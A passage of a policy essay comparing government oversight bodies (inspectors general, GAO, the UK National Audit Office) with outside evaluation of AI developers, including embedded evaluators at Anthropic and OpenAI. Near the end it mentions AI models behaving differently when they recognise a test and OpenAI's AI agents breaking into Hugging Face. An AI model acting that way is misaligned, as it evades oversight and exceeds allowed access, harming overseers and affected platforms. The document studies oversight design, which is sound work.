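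- *Investigative receivables and recoveries* ($20.6 billion) are mostly what defendants owe after criminal and civil cases, including fines, restitution and settlements. Voluntary repayments also count.

A questioned cost isn't necessarily wasted money. The Agriculture Department's IG questioned more than $548 million in grants from a relief programme for farm and food workers because the agency in charge could not show how it had checked that 15 grantees were using the money properly. That was a failure of oversight, but most of the money may still have gone to the right people.

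A single audit can also make up a large share of the government-wide total. In January 2025 the Homeland Security IG reported $8.1 billion in questioned costs and $1.5 billion in excessive commitments in pandemic grants from FEMA, the disaster agency (Cuffari, 2025, *From the Desk of Inspector General*). If CIGIE counted both sums in full, this one report supplied about a fifth of the year's audit savings. Some savings may be counted twice, since more than one IG can report the same audit of a military contractor.

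Inspectors general issued 27% fewer reports in 2023 than in 2021 but claimed 25% more in savings, so claimed savings are a poor measure of how much work they did.

### How far the return falls

Because managers can reject audit recommendations, the sums they accept are a better guide than the sums IGs propose. CIGIE's report for 2025 gives no total for the sums managers accepted, perhaps because Congress simplified IGs' reporting duties in 2022. The latest year with both figures is 2023, for which Greenblatt (2024) put the return at $26 per dollar on a budget of about $3.5 billion.

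That year, IGs recommended $82.2 billion in audit savings. Managers accepted $14.4 billion, some of it from earlier years' audits, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President*. Adding the $10.9 billion from investigations gives a return of about $7 for every dollar spent on IGs.

| What counts as a return | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All potential savings | $22 | $26 | $17 |
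| Accepted audit savings plus all investigative sums | $21 | $7 | Not published |
| Investigative sums only | $3.50 | $3.10 | $5.30 |
| One-tenth of investigative sums | $0.35 | $0.31 | $0.53 |

The return hardly fell in 2021, because managers accepted $60.5 billion in audit savings, close to the $62.7 billion that IGs had recommended. But CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for that year began to count findings that managers had accepted late. Under the old method, the accepted total would have been $48 billion.

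Timing may explain some of the drop in 2023 too, since managers would not yet have ruled on many audits from late in the year. A longer period gives a fairer picture. From 2013 to 2023 IGs recommended about $572 billion in audit savings and managers accepted about $297 billion, or 52%. (These totals come from adding up CIGIE's yearly figures, because some of its printed totals leave out several years.)

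Even an accepted saving may not materialize, and offenders often pay much less than courts order. GAO's *Federal Criminal Restitution* (2018) reports that courts ordered federal offenders to pay $33.9 billion in restitution in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, while prosecutors' offices collected $2.95 billion. By the end of that period, offenders owed $110 billion, of which the offices considered $100 billion uncollectible.

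The amount collected was 9% of the amount ordered, but this isn't a true collection rate. Half of the money collected came from older debts, as The Journalist's Resource points out, and offenders may pay some of the newer debts later. Still, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restitution in Federal Criminal Cases*, prosecutors will probably never secure more than $1 of every $10 owed.

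The last row of the table applies that rate to everything IGs claim from investigations. The result is too low, because companies that settle civil cases can usually pay. CIGIE doesn't separate civil from criminal sums, so the cash return from investigations in 2023 could be anywhere from about 31 cents to $3.10 per dollar.

CIGIE also gives no total for the cash that agencies recovered after audits, but the General Services Administration's IG publishes its own figure. In fiscal year 2022 it identified nearly $468 million in potential savings and recovered more than $127 million, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress*. If other offices recovered a similar share, IGs would still more than pay for themselves, but the return would be closer to $5 than $17 per dollar spent.

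### Why some offices look more productive

Hudak and Wallack (2015), in *Sometimes cutting budgets raise deficits*, calculated returns for IG offices at 18 departments and agencies, and for the enforcement division of the IRS, from 2010 to 2014. They divided each office's audit and investigative returns by its budget. A few offices with very large returns pulled the mean annual return for IGs up to $13.41 per dollar of budget, while the median was $6.38.

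Social Security's IG had the highest return, $43.60 for every dollar spent, and the VA's had the second highest, according to VA OIG (2015). The IGs at the Justice Department and the Treasury returned less than they cost.

This ranking mostly reflects what each agency does. Social Security was paying out more than $800 billion a year, so its IG had plenty of improper payments to find. The Justice Department's IG spends more of its time on misconduct and management. In 2021, for instance, it reported on the FBI's handling of sexual abuse by a USA Gymnastics doctor. The report was valuable but added almost nothing to the office's financial return. Hudak and Wallack themselves warn that a low return need not mean a poor office.

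Hudak and Wallack are less careful when they conclude that cutting an IG's budget by a dollar costs the government more than a dollar. An average return of $6 doesn't mean that the last dollar brings in $6, because an office with less money would presumably drop its least promising cases first. In their own IRS figures, the agency's budget fell by 11% from 2010 to 2014, yet it recovered almost as much money in 2014 as in 2010. They credit greater efficiency and argue that the IRS would have recovered even more with a larger budget. They may be right, but we can't tell from the average return.

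### Compliance, performance and capacity

In *Monitoring Government*, Light distinguished three ways to hold an agency accountable. *Compliance* means checking whether people followed the rules, then correcting or punishing those who did not. *Performance* means giving people incentives to achieve good results. *Capacity-building* means giving the agency the staff, training, systems and structure it needs to do its job well.

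Suppose an agency keeps sending benefits to people who have died. A compliance audit would identify the improper payments and the employees who skipped a check. A performance approach would reward managers for reducing the error rate. Capacity-building might mean buying a database that flags deaths before payments go out.

Light argued that IGs favour compliance, partly because they can count the results. Within a year, an IG can tell Congress how many dollars auditors questioned and how many people prosecutors convicted, and members can claim some of the credit. An improvement such as a better database costs money at the start, takes years to produce benefits, and gives members no wrongdoer to name at a hearing.

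CIGIE's statistics fit his argument well. They cover dollars, indictments, prosecutions, civil actions, bans on contractors and disciplinary measures, but not whether any programme achieved more. CIGIE acknowledges that many recommendations have no dollar value, so the statistics leave out much of what IGs ask agencies to do.

But IGs also do other kinds of work. In 2025, in an example of capacity-building, the housing department's IG assessed how well three bodies, including New York City's housing authority, were set up to prevent fraud, and recommended better planning and regular risk assessments. In 2023 CIGIE gave its highest award to a VA team that examined the records of 480 patients with suicidal behaviour to find ways of preventing deaths.

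Kathryn Newcomer, a public administration scholar at George Washington University, drew on surveys of IGs in *The Changing Nature of Accountability* (1998) to describe how their job was widening from compliance towards judging how well programmes work. Her surveys show what IGs think their job is, but they can't establish whether the programmes improved.

### Recommendations that agencies have not carried out

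Another measure is how often agencies do what IGs recommend. In 2021, 58 IG offices listed more than 12,800 open recommendations on their shared website. By October 2022 the number had reached 17,188, according to CIGIE.

Most of that increase came from 14 more offices joining the list. The average per office rose only from about 221 to 239. An open recommendation may also be a month or ten years old, and an agency may be working on it. Separate counts by age and importance would be much more informative.

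Closing a recommendation doesn't prove that an agency has improved, either. After the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration identified $55.6 million in possibly fraudulent refund cheques in 2025, the IRS agreed to act and gave employees more training on checking callers' identities. To know whether this worked, someone would have to measure how many fraudulent refunds the IRS sent out afterwards.

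### Why cause is hard to show

Every Cabinet department has an IG, so researchers can't compare them with similar departments that lack one. Congress also didn't choose at random which agencies got IGs first, or how much money each office would have. An agency that got its IG after a scandal might have improved anyway because of the pressure the scandal created.

Larger IG offices also tend to find more. If Congress doubles an IG's staff and the office then reports twice as much fraud, the agency looks worse even if it hasn't changed. Comparing agencies doesn't solve this, because the agencies with the most money at risk usually have the largest IG offices.

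Deterrence is the hardest effect to see, because fraud that never happens leaves no record. Imagine two agencies that would each lose $100 million to fraud without an IG:

| | Weak IG | Strong IG |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud deterred | $10 million | $80 million |
| Fraud that still happens | $90 million | $20 million |
| Amount the IG recovers | $30 million | $15 million |
| Final loss | $60 million | $5 million |

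The weak IG recovers twice as much money as the strong one, even though its agency loses twelve times as much. An IG who deterred all fraud would have a return of zero because there would be no stolen money to recover.

The same problem makes changes over time hard to interpret. POGO's *Rating Watchdogs* notes that the health department IG's return on its Medicare and Medicaid work fell from eight dollars in 2014 to five. This could be because its investigators became less effective or because health providers became more honest, and the ratio doesn't show which.

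### Random audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Experiments avoid these problems by choosing at random whom to audit, so that any later difference between the groups probably comes from the audit.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken describes an experiment in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Before construction began, he told randomly chosen villages that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit them. The other villages faced the usual chance of about 4%.

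Olken measured the result independently of the auditors' findings. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and his team checked local prices and wages. He then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average.

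This is strong evidence that audits deter theft, which CIGIE's figures can't show. But an IG cannot promise to audit every project, and a smaller increase in the chance of an audit might deter much less theft. Some officials also seem to have found another way to benefit, since more of their relatives got jobs on the audited projects, which auditors who check only the accounts may miss.

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began a permanent programme that used public lotteries to choose municipalities, then sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Some municipalities were chosen more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that were getting their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made subsequent legal action, such as a prosecution,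 about 20% more likely.

The economists attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of legal and other consequences besides losing an election. This supports the idea that an audit works better when someone outside the audited body can act on it. But the effect is modest, and the study doesn't isolate the value of outside reporting, because every audited municipality had the same reporting rules.

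In both countries the auditors came from a higher level of government, and the officials they examined could not dismiss them. A federal IG works permanently inside the agency, which should make it easier to spot problems and follow them up. But the IG may depend on the agency head for records, money and sometimes a job. Neither study can establish which effect is larger.

### Auditors whom the company did not choose

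An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat bears more directly on who should control an auditor. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and to send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers often choose their outside evaluators.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested a change to this arrangement at about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

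Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, although independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to see accurate readings.

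Under the old system, the plants' auditors already sent their reports to an outside body, yet many of the reports were false. Reporting to an outside body is of little use if the audited organisation can choose an auditor who will tell it what it wants to hear. This is a good reason to worry about agency heads who appoint their own IGs, and about presidents who give the job to a Secretary's former adviser.

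The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. Gujarat's auditors also had an unusually simple task. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again the next week, but it is harder to repeat an IG's judgement that a department misled Congress or managed a programme badly. Repeat checks would therefore be the hardest of the three changes to apply to IGs' work, but an IG's office could adopt independent selection and payment without them.

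## Would an office attached to the legislature do better?

When Trump removed more than a dozen IGs in January 2025, he couldn't remove Gene Dodaro, the Comptroller General. Dodaro led the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which belongs to Congress and can audit every department. GAO spent much of that year investigating whether the administration was illegally withholding money, and Dodaro stayed until his term ended on 29 December.

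An audit office that belongs to the legislature is much safer from the executive than an IG is. But its staff work outside the agencies they audit, and the party that controls the legislature can cut its budget or help a president choose its next head.

### Who runs the Government Accountability Office

The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. When the post becomes vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders and senior committee members from both parties recommends at least three candidates. The President then nominates someone, and the Senate votes on the nomination.

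Only Congress, not the President, can remove the Comptroller General, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution on stated grounds such as neglect of duty. A joint resolution needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

GAO also has a better rule for vacancies. According to GAO's *Comptroller General*, the outgoing head designates a GAO officer or employee to run the office until the Senate confirms a successor. Orice Williams Brown, who had worked at GAO for three decades, took over on 30 December 2025. Trump replaced several acting IGs in 2025, but he had no similar way to install an acting head at GAO.

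GAO's place in the legislative branch protected it in another way in 2025. The White House tried to put a team from DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting group, inside GAO. GAO refused, saying it worked for Congress and was not subject to executive orders, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025). An IG's office could not have given that answer, because it is part of the executive branch.

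### Getting records out of agencies

GAO has a broad legal right to agency records, with exceptions for some intelligence work. If an agency refuses, the Comptroller General can write to its head, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. But the President or the director of OMB can block a lawsuit over certain records by certifying that their release would seriously impair the government's operations.

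GAO first sued for records in 2002, after Vice President Dick Cheney refused to reveal whom his energy task force had met. Two House Democrats had asked GAO to examine the task force. In *Walker v. Cheney*, Judge John Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether Cheney had to hand over the records. He held that David Walker, then Comptroller General, had suffered no personal injury that entitled him to sue. He also found Congress's interest too general, partly because neither chamber nor any committee had authorised the lawsuit or issued a subpoena.

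Walker did not appeal. In 2017 Congress expressly authorised GAO to sue for records, which answers part of Bates's objection, but a court could still ask what injury GAO has suffered. GAO's access therefore depends heavily on whether Congress supports it in a dispute.

That support was weak in 2025 and 2026. GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had met "significant access issues", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. They named OMB, the Departments of Housing, Commerce and Education, and the Small Business Administration as particularly uncooperative. Some agencies refused because the audit request had come from a committee's senior minority member, who at the time was always a Democrat. That argument will no longer work against Democrats once they chair the committees in January 2027.

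When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would not cooperate with a review of its staff cuts, GAO had to rely on court filings, official notices and press releases. GAO also asked the White House and 25 agencies about DOGE's staff. Nine agencies gave detailed answers and ten gave nothing, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. The White House answered some questions but supplied no documents.

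GAO's general counsel told NOTUS that GAO still gets what it needs for most of its work. Earlier administrations also stalled. Biden's Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information, and members of Congress had to intervene. GAO doesn't count how many of its audits meet resistance, so it is hard to know how much worse the problem has become.

### The disputes over withheld money

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the president propose that Congress cancel spending it has already approved. The president may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal, but must release it if Congress does not agree. GAO reports on whether presidents follow these rules.

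In April 2025 GAO had 39 investigations open under the Act, and Dodaro testified that only three agencies had given it the information it needed (Sen. Murray's office's *Top Watchdog Says It’s Opened 39 Impoundment Investigations*). Some findings came too late to be very useful. In October 2026 GAO concluded that the health department had illegally withheld $78 million for research the year before, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*.

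GAO can be much faster when it doesn't need an agency's help. On 25 September 2026, Trump proposed cancelling more than $800 million, five days before the money expired and while the House was away. GAO called the move illegal on 29 September, as Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports. It could judge the case largely from Trump's message and the Act.

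But GAO can't order anyone to release money, and OMB's director, Russell Vought, had already told agencies to treat its opinions as "non-binding". GAO can sue under the Act but has done so only once, against the Ford administration over housing funds, according to POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*. A spokesperson called a lawsuit a "last resort" (MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*).

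GAO's power to sue became more important in September 2025, when the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion in foreign aid. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025), the justices found that the government had made a "sufficient showing" that private organisations can't sue under the Act, but warned that this was not a final ruling. Some press reports and senators have since overstated the order, describing GAO as the only body that can sue.

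GAO had still not sued by mid-November 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*, relaying Politico's reporting. GAO's caution is understandable, since it lost *Walker v. Cheney* and a second defeat could make its threats worthless. But if GAO never sues, OMB won't worry much about those threats either.

### What a hostile majority can do

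In 2025 House Republicans tried to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and to require Congress's approval before it could sue over withheld money. They failed, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026). In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, for a smaller cut of 25% and a similar limit on lawsuits. The cut would eliminate about 1,000 GAO jobs, according to Legis1, or roughly 30% of the workforce that Congress funded for 2026. The cut had not become law by early December.

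The choice of Dodaro's successor is the more serious test. According to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*, the 2010 selection process took a year and included interviews with 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed Dodaro without opposition. On 16 November 2026, after Republicans lost the midterm elections, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, who is OMB's deputy director for management and therefore also executive chair of CIGIE. If the Senate confirms him, he will take over GAO's investigations of OMB, which he helped to run.

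The selection commission never met, according to Senator Gary Peters, a Democratic member. *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), a partisan RedState article that cites Roll Call, reports that the commission's six Republican members submitted three names, including Ueland's. It also points out that the law does not expressly require both parties to agree. But Dodaro and Walker had already argued in an opinion article that the commission must draw up the list jointly. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure it had followed the spirit.

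Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee to lead the GAO, promised senators that he would not be "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". More than 20 former IGs opposed him, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. A Senate committee approved him on 1 December by eight votes to seven, with every Democrat against, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Thom Tillis is keeping him out of a group vote on nominees, according to Heckman (2026) in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, and several other Republicans have doubts about him.

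A 15-year term would protect a partisan Comptroller General as well as it protected Dodaro. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* reports one analyst's view that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they then held the White House and both chambers of Congress. They would still have to cite one of the legal grounds for removal.

### The UK National Audit Office

The UK has tried harder to protect its auditor from the majority, and it needs to, because the government normally controls the House of Commons. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), is an officer of the Commons and serves a single ten-year term. The Prime Minister proposes a candidate to the Commons but first needs the agreement of the MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, traditionally a member of the opposition. The monarch then appoints the candidate, and can remove them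 from office only if both Houses of Parliament ask.

The Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs, examines the NAO's budget request and presents it to the Commons. The commission takes the Treasury's advice into account, but the Treasury doesn't set the budget, and the Leader of the House is the only minister on the commission.

The Comptroller and Auditor General decides what to examine, after considering the committee's suggestions, but may not question the merits of a policy's objectives. The NAO can therefore report that a prison-building programme wasted money, but not that the government should build fewer prisons.

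Under the UK's rule, a president would have needed a senior Democrat's agreement to nominate Ueland. Congress might struggle to impose that requirement on a president by law. The Senate could adopt a similar rule for its own confirmation votes, though a later majority could repeal it.

| | IG of a Cabinet department | GAO | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | President, with the Senate's consent | President, with the Senate's consent, after a commission suggests names | Monarch, after the Prime Minister, an opposition MP and the Commons agree |
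| Who removes the head | President, who must notify Congress | Congress, by impeachment or a joint resolution on stated grounds | Monarch, if both Houses ask |
| Who pays | Congress, but OMB proposes the budget and releases the money | Congress; OMB can't change the request | Commons, on a proposal from the Public Accounts Commission |
| Access | Right to agency records; staff inside the agency | Right to records; may have to sue | Right to documents; audits departments' accounts every year |
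| How early it sees problems | Often early, through staff and whistleblowers | Usually later, after Congress asks for an audit | Some during yearly audits, others in later studies |
| Who receives findings | Agency head, Congress and usually the public | Congress and usually the public | Commons and the public |
| Does it investigate crime? | Yes | No, it refers suspected crimes | No, it refers suspected crimes |

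### Closeness or distance?

Paul Martin, the USAID IG, published his warning about unspent aid three weeks after Trump took office. More than a year after DOGE began work, GAO was still struggling to get basic facts about its staff. But Trump removed Martin the day after his warning, while Dodaro, GAO's head, angered the White House for months and kept his job. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they fit the general pattern that insiders learn more quickly but face more risk than outsiders when they speak.

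An IG can struggle to get access even from inside a department, as Joseph Cuffari's complaints about the Homeland Security Department show. But an IG at least has employees in the building who can notice that something is missing. Some agencies haven't even acknowledged GAO's audits.

Being outside the agencies also lets GAO follow a problem across several of them. The Treasury needs Social Security's death records to avoid paying dead people. GAO recommended that Congress let the two agencies share the data, and Congress allowed it for a three-year trial. In its first year, the trial helped the Treasury identify, prevent or recover $109 million in payment errors, according to Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Congress has since made the sharing permanent. An IG at either agency could have spotted the problem, but solving it took both agencies and a new law.

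GAO attributes $62.7 billion in financial benefits to its work in fiscal year 2025, or about $68 for every dollar of its budget. IGs claimed about $17 for every dollar of theirs. GAO's figure is impressive, especially since GAO counts benefits only after Congress or an agency has acted. But GAO calculates the figure itself and includes savings from laws that Congress might have passed anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that oversight works better from outside the executive branch.

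Congress also largely decides what GAO examines. Brown reports that at least 95% of GAO's resources go to work that Congress has requested or required by law. An IG has more freedom to pursue a suspicion that no committee has raised.

Moving all IGs to Congress would also probably strip their offices of the power to search homes and make arrests, because under *Bowsher v. Synar* an official whom Congress can remove can't execute the law. Congress could take over the audits, but the criminal investigators would have to stay in the executive branch.

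### What GAO proposed for inspectors general

In June 2020, weeks after Trump replaced several IGs, GAO set out options for protecting them. It started from the view that an audit office inside an agency can be independent if the law gives it enough protection. Its options included:

- allowing a president or agency head to remove an IG only for cause
- requiring notice and detailed reasons before a president puts an IG on leave
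- choosing acting IGs from the office's own staff
- making IGs withdraw from work where they have a conflict, and tell Congress who will cover it

Congress adopted versions of the second and third options in 2022. After *Slaughter*, it probably can't adopt the first for Cabinet IGs. The fourth is still available and would suit former advisers such as Cheryl Mason.

None of the options would merge IG offices. In 2002 GAO suggested that folding small offices into larger ones could make them more independent, but small agencies would have less daily contact with their IG. Consolidation therefore involves the same trade-off between independence and closeness to the agency.

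### Did GAO make up for weakened inspectors general?

GAO and the IGs already depend on each other. GAO writes the standards for IGs' audits, meets with them to avoid duplicating work, and reviews their offices when Congress asks. IGs are responsible for the yearly audits of most large departments' accounts, and GAO uses those audits when it examines the whole government's accounts. GAO also has its own small IG office.

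GAO did some work after January 2025 that a strong IG might have done, such as checking whether DOGE's staff had completed ethics training. But it probably replaced only a small part of what IGs could no longer do. According to Brown, GAO's appropriation has been flat since 2024, and its staff was due to fall from 3,556 full-time equivalents in 2025 to 3,353 in 2026.

GAO also faced some of the same obstruction, including from the Education Department, which René Rocque had complained about a year earlier. The gap is even bigger in investigations, because cabinet IGs' offices were issuing far fewer investigative reports by late 2025 and GAO has no criminal investigators to take over those cases.

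## How much outside oversight do AI developers accept now?

In the second half of 2026, two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Both companies choose their evaluators and limit what they can see. Anthropic lets one of its evaluators, the nonprofit METR, publish its findings without approval and gives it access close to an employee's. OpenAI's evaluators get much less access. Neither arrangement is internal audit, the corporate function that most resembles an IG's office.

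### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies building the most capable AI models should each have an internal audit team to check their risk management. He uses "internal audit" more narrowly than people who apply it to any check a company does on itself. Staff who test a model for dangerous capabilities count as internal auditors in his sense only if they are also independent of senior management.

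Schuett thinks an internal audit team could find risk controls that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the danger. Employees could also bring concerns to it. He cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries, although this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

He also accepts that internal audit would slow developers down, that its value depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice, and that senior managers can capture it.

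Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine the practical choices. The first is what to audit:

| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether safety tests reflect how the model really behaves | Fast | High |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work | Moderately fast | Medium |
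| Governance | Whether board oversight and release decisions work | Slowly | Low |

Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but people keep finding new ways around the model's safeguards. Such an audit also can't establish whether someone could steal the model. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining all three levels, despite the expense.

Audits are also difficult to time. The memo cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited once a year could release three between audits. More frequent or continuous audits would keep up better but take more of the development and safety teams' time.

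A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor could see the most sensitive material and give each specialist only what the job requires. Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can't tell whether the company follows them, so they also need interviews, incident records and sometimes code. But each extra person with access to code adds to the risk of a leak.

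The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already points towards something like internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 requires a company that signs the code to make someone responsible for assessing whether its management of the gravest risks works. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does the assessment and doesn't have to use an outsider, so it could comply without creating any external reporting line.

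In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Developers mostly commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certifications. Some may also have had their accounts audited, but a board can't learn from a financial audit whether the company's safety controls work.

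### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside an AI developer, ideally with access close to an employee's. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why outside testing just before release is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which can't be examined by testing the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

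Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into a platform that other developers use to share models. The problem arose so early in development that testing a finished model could not have caught it.

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building.

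Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, found several flaws and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the nonprofits couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers of the summary couldn't judge how much was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

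AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable, since METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the evaluators asked for

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access".

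On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. It also thought evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence the company's decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to test specific safety claims and publish the results. One example is a claim that training didn't encourage a model to undermine its controls.

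The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had too little time and too few people for more access alone to have helped much. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers initially got two days on site and eventually six in total. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

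Evaluators will find it harder to influence decisions. An IG whose recommendations the agency ignores can turn to Congress, but an embedded evaluator has no similar body to turn to unless a law or an agreement provides one.

### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

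The accord is voluntary and seems to require less than Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". An evaluator could provide such an assessment after a week of reading selected documents, without anything like an employee's access.

### What Anthropic gives METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report in CNA. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

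Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly without revealing the withheld information. This is a clear improvement on the terms at OpenAI in the summer, because readers can learn that METR considers a redaction unjustified. Congress similarly learns when the Attorney General blocks an audit to protect secrets.

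The limits on access could still cause disputes. One person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR can complain publicly about a redaction, but it can't assess information it isn't shown.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- *First tier.* Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
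- *Second tier.* Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and they can dispute the redactions publicly.
- *Third tier.* Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This lets Anthropic build trust gradually, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason not to upset the company that decides whether it moves up a tier. An acting IG who wants the permanent job has a similar incentive.

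Anthropic negotiated its terms. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic's leaders compare its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks. METR's staff also work inside the company, but bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR is a private nonprofit whose access depends on Anthropic's agreement.

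### The dispute over Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting company. Under a partnership announced on 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

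Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. It acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports that view.

Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

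The evaluators have the better argument. Accenture has many other clients and may not need Anthropic's money, but it presumably hopes to profit from the partnership, which a damaging report could hurt. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published in October, evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Those criteria would be stronger if they also excluded firms with a large commercial interest in the developer's success.

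METR is funded by donations and public bodies, and takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company. It has more access and more freedom to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, whose partnerships are at an earlier stage.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations:

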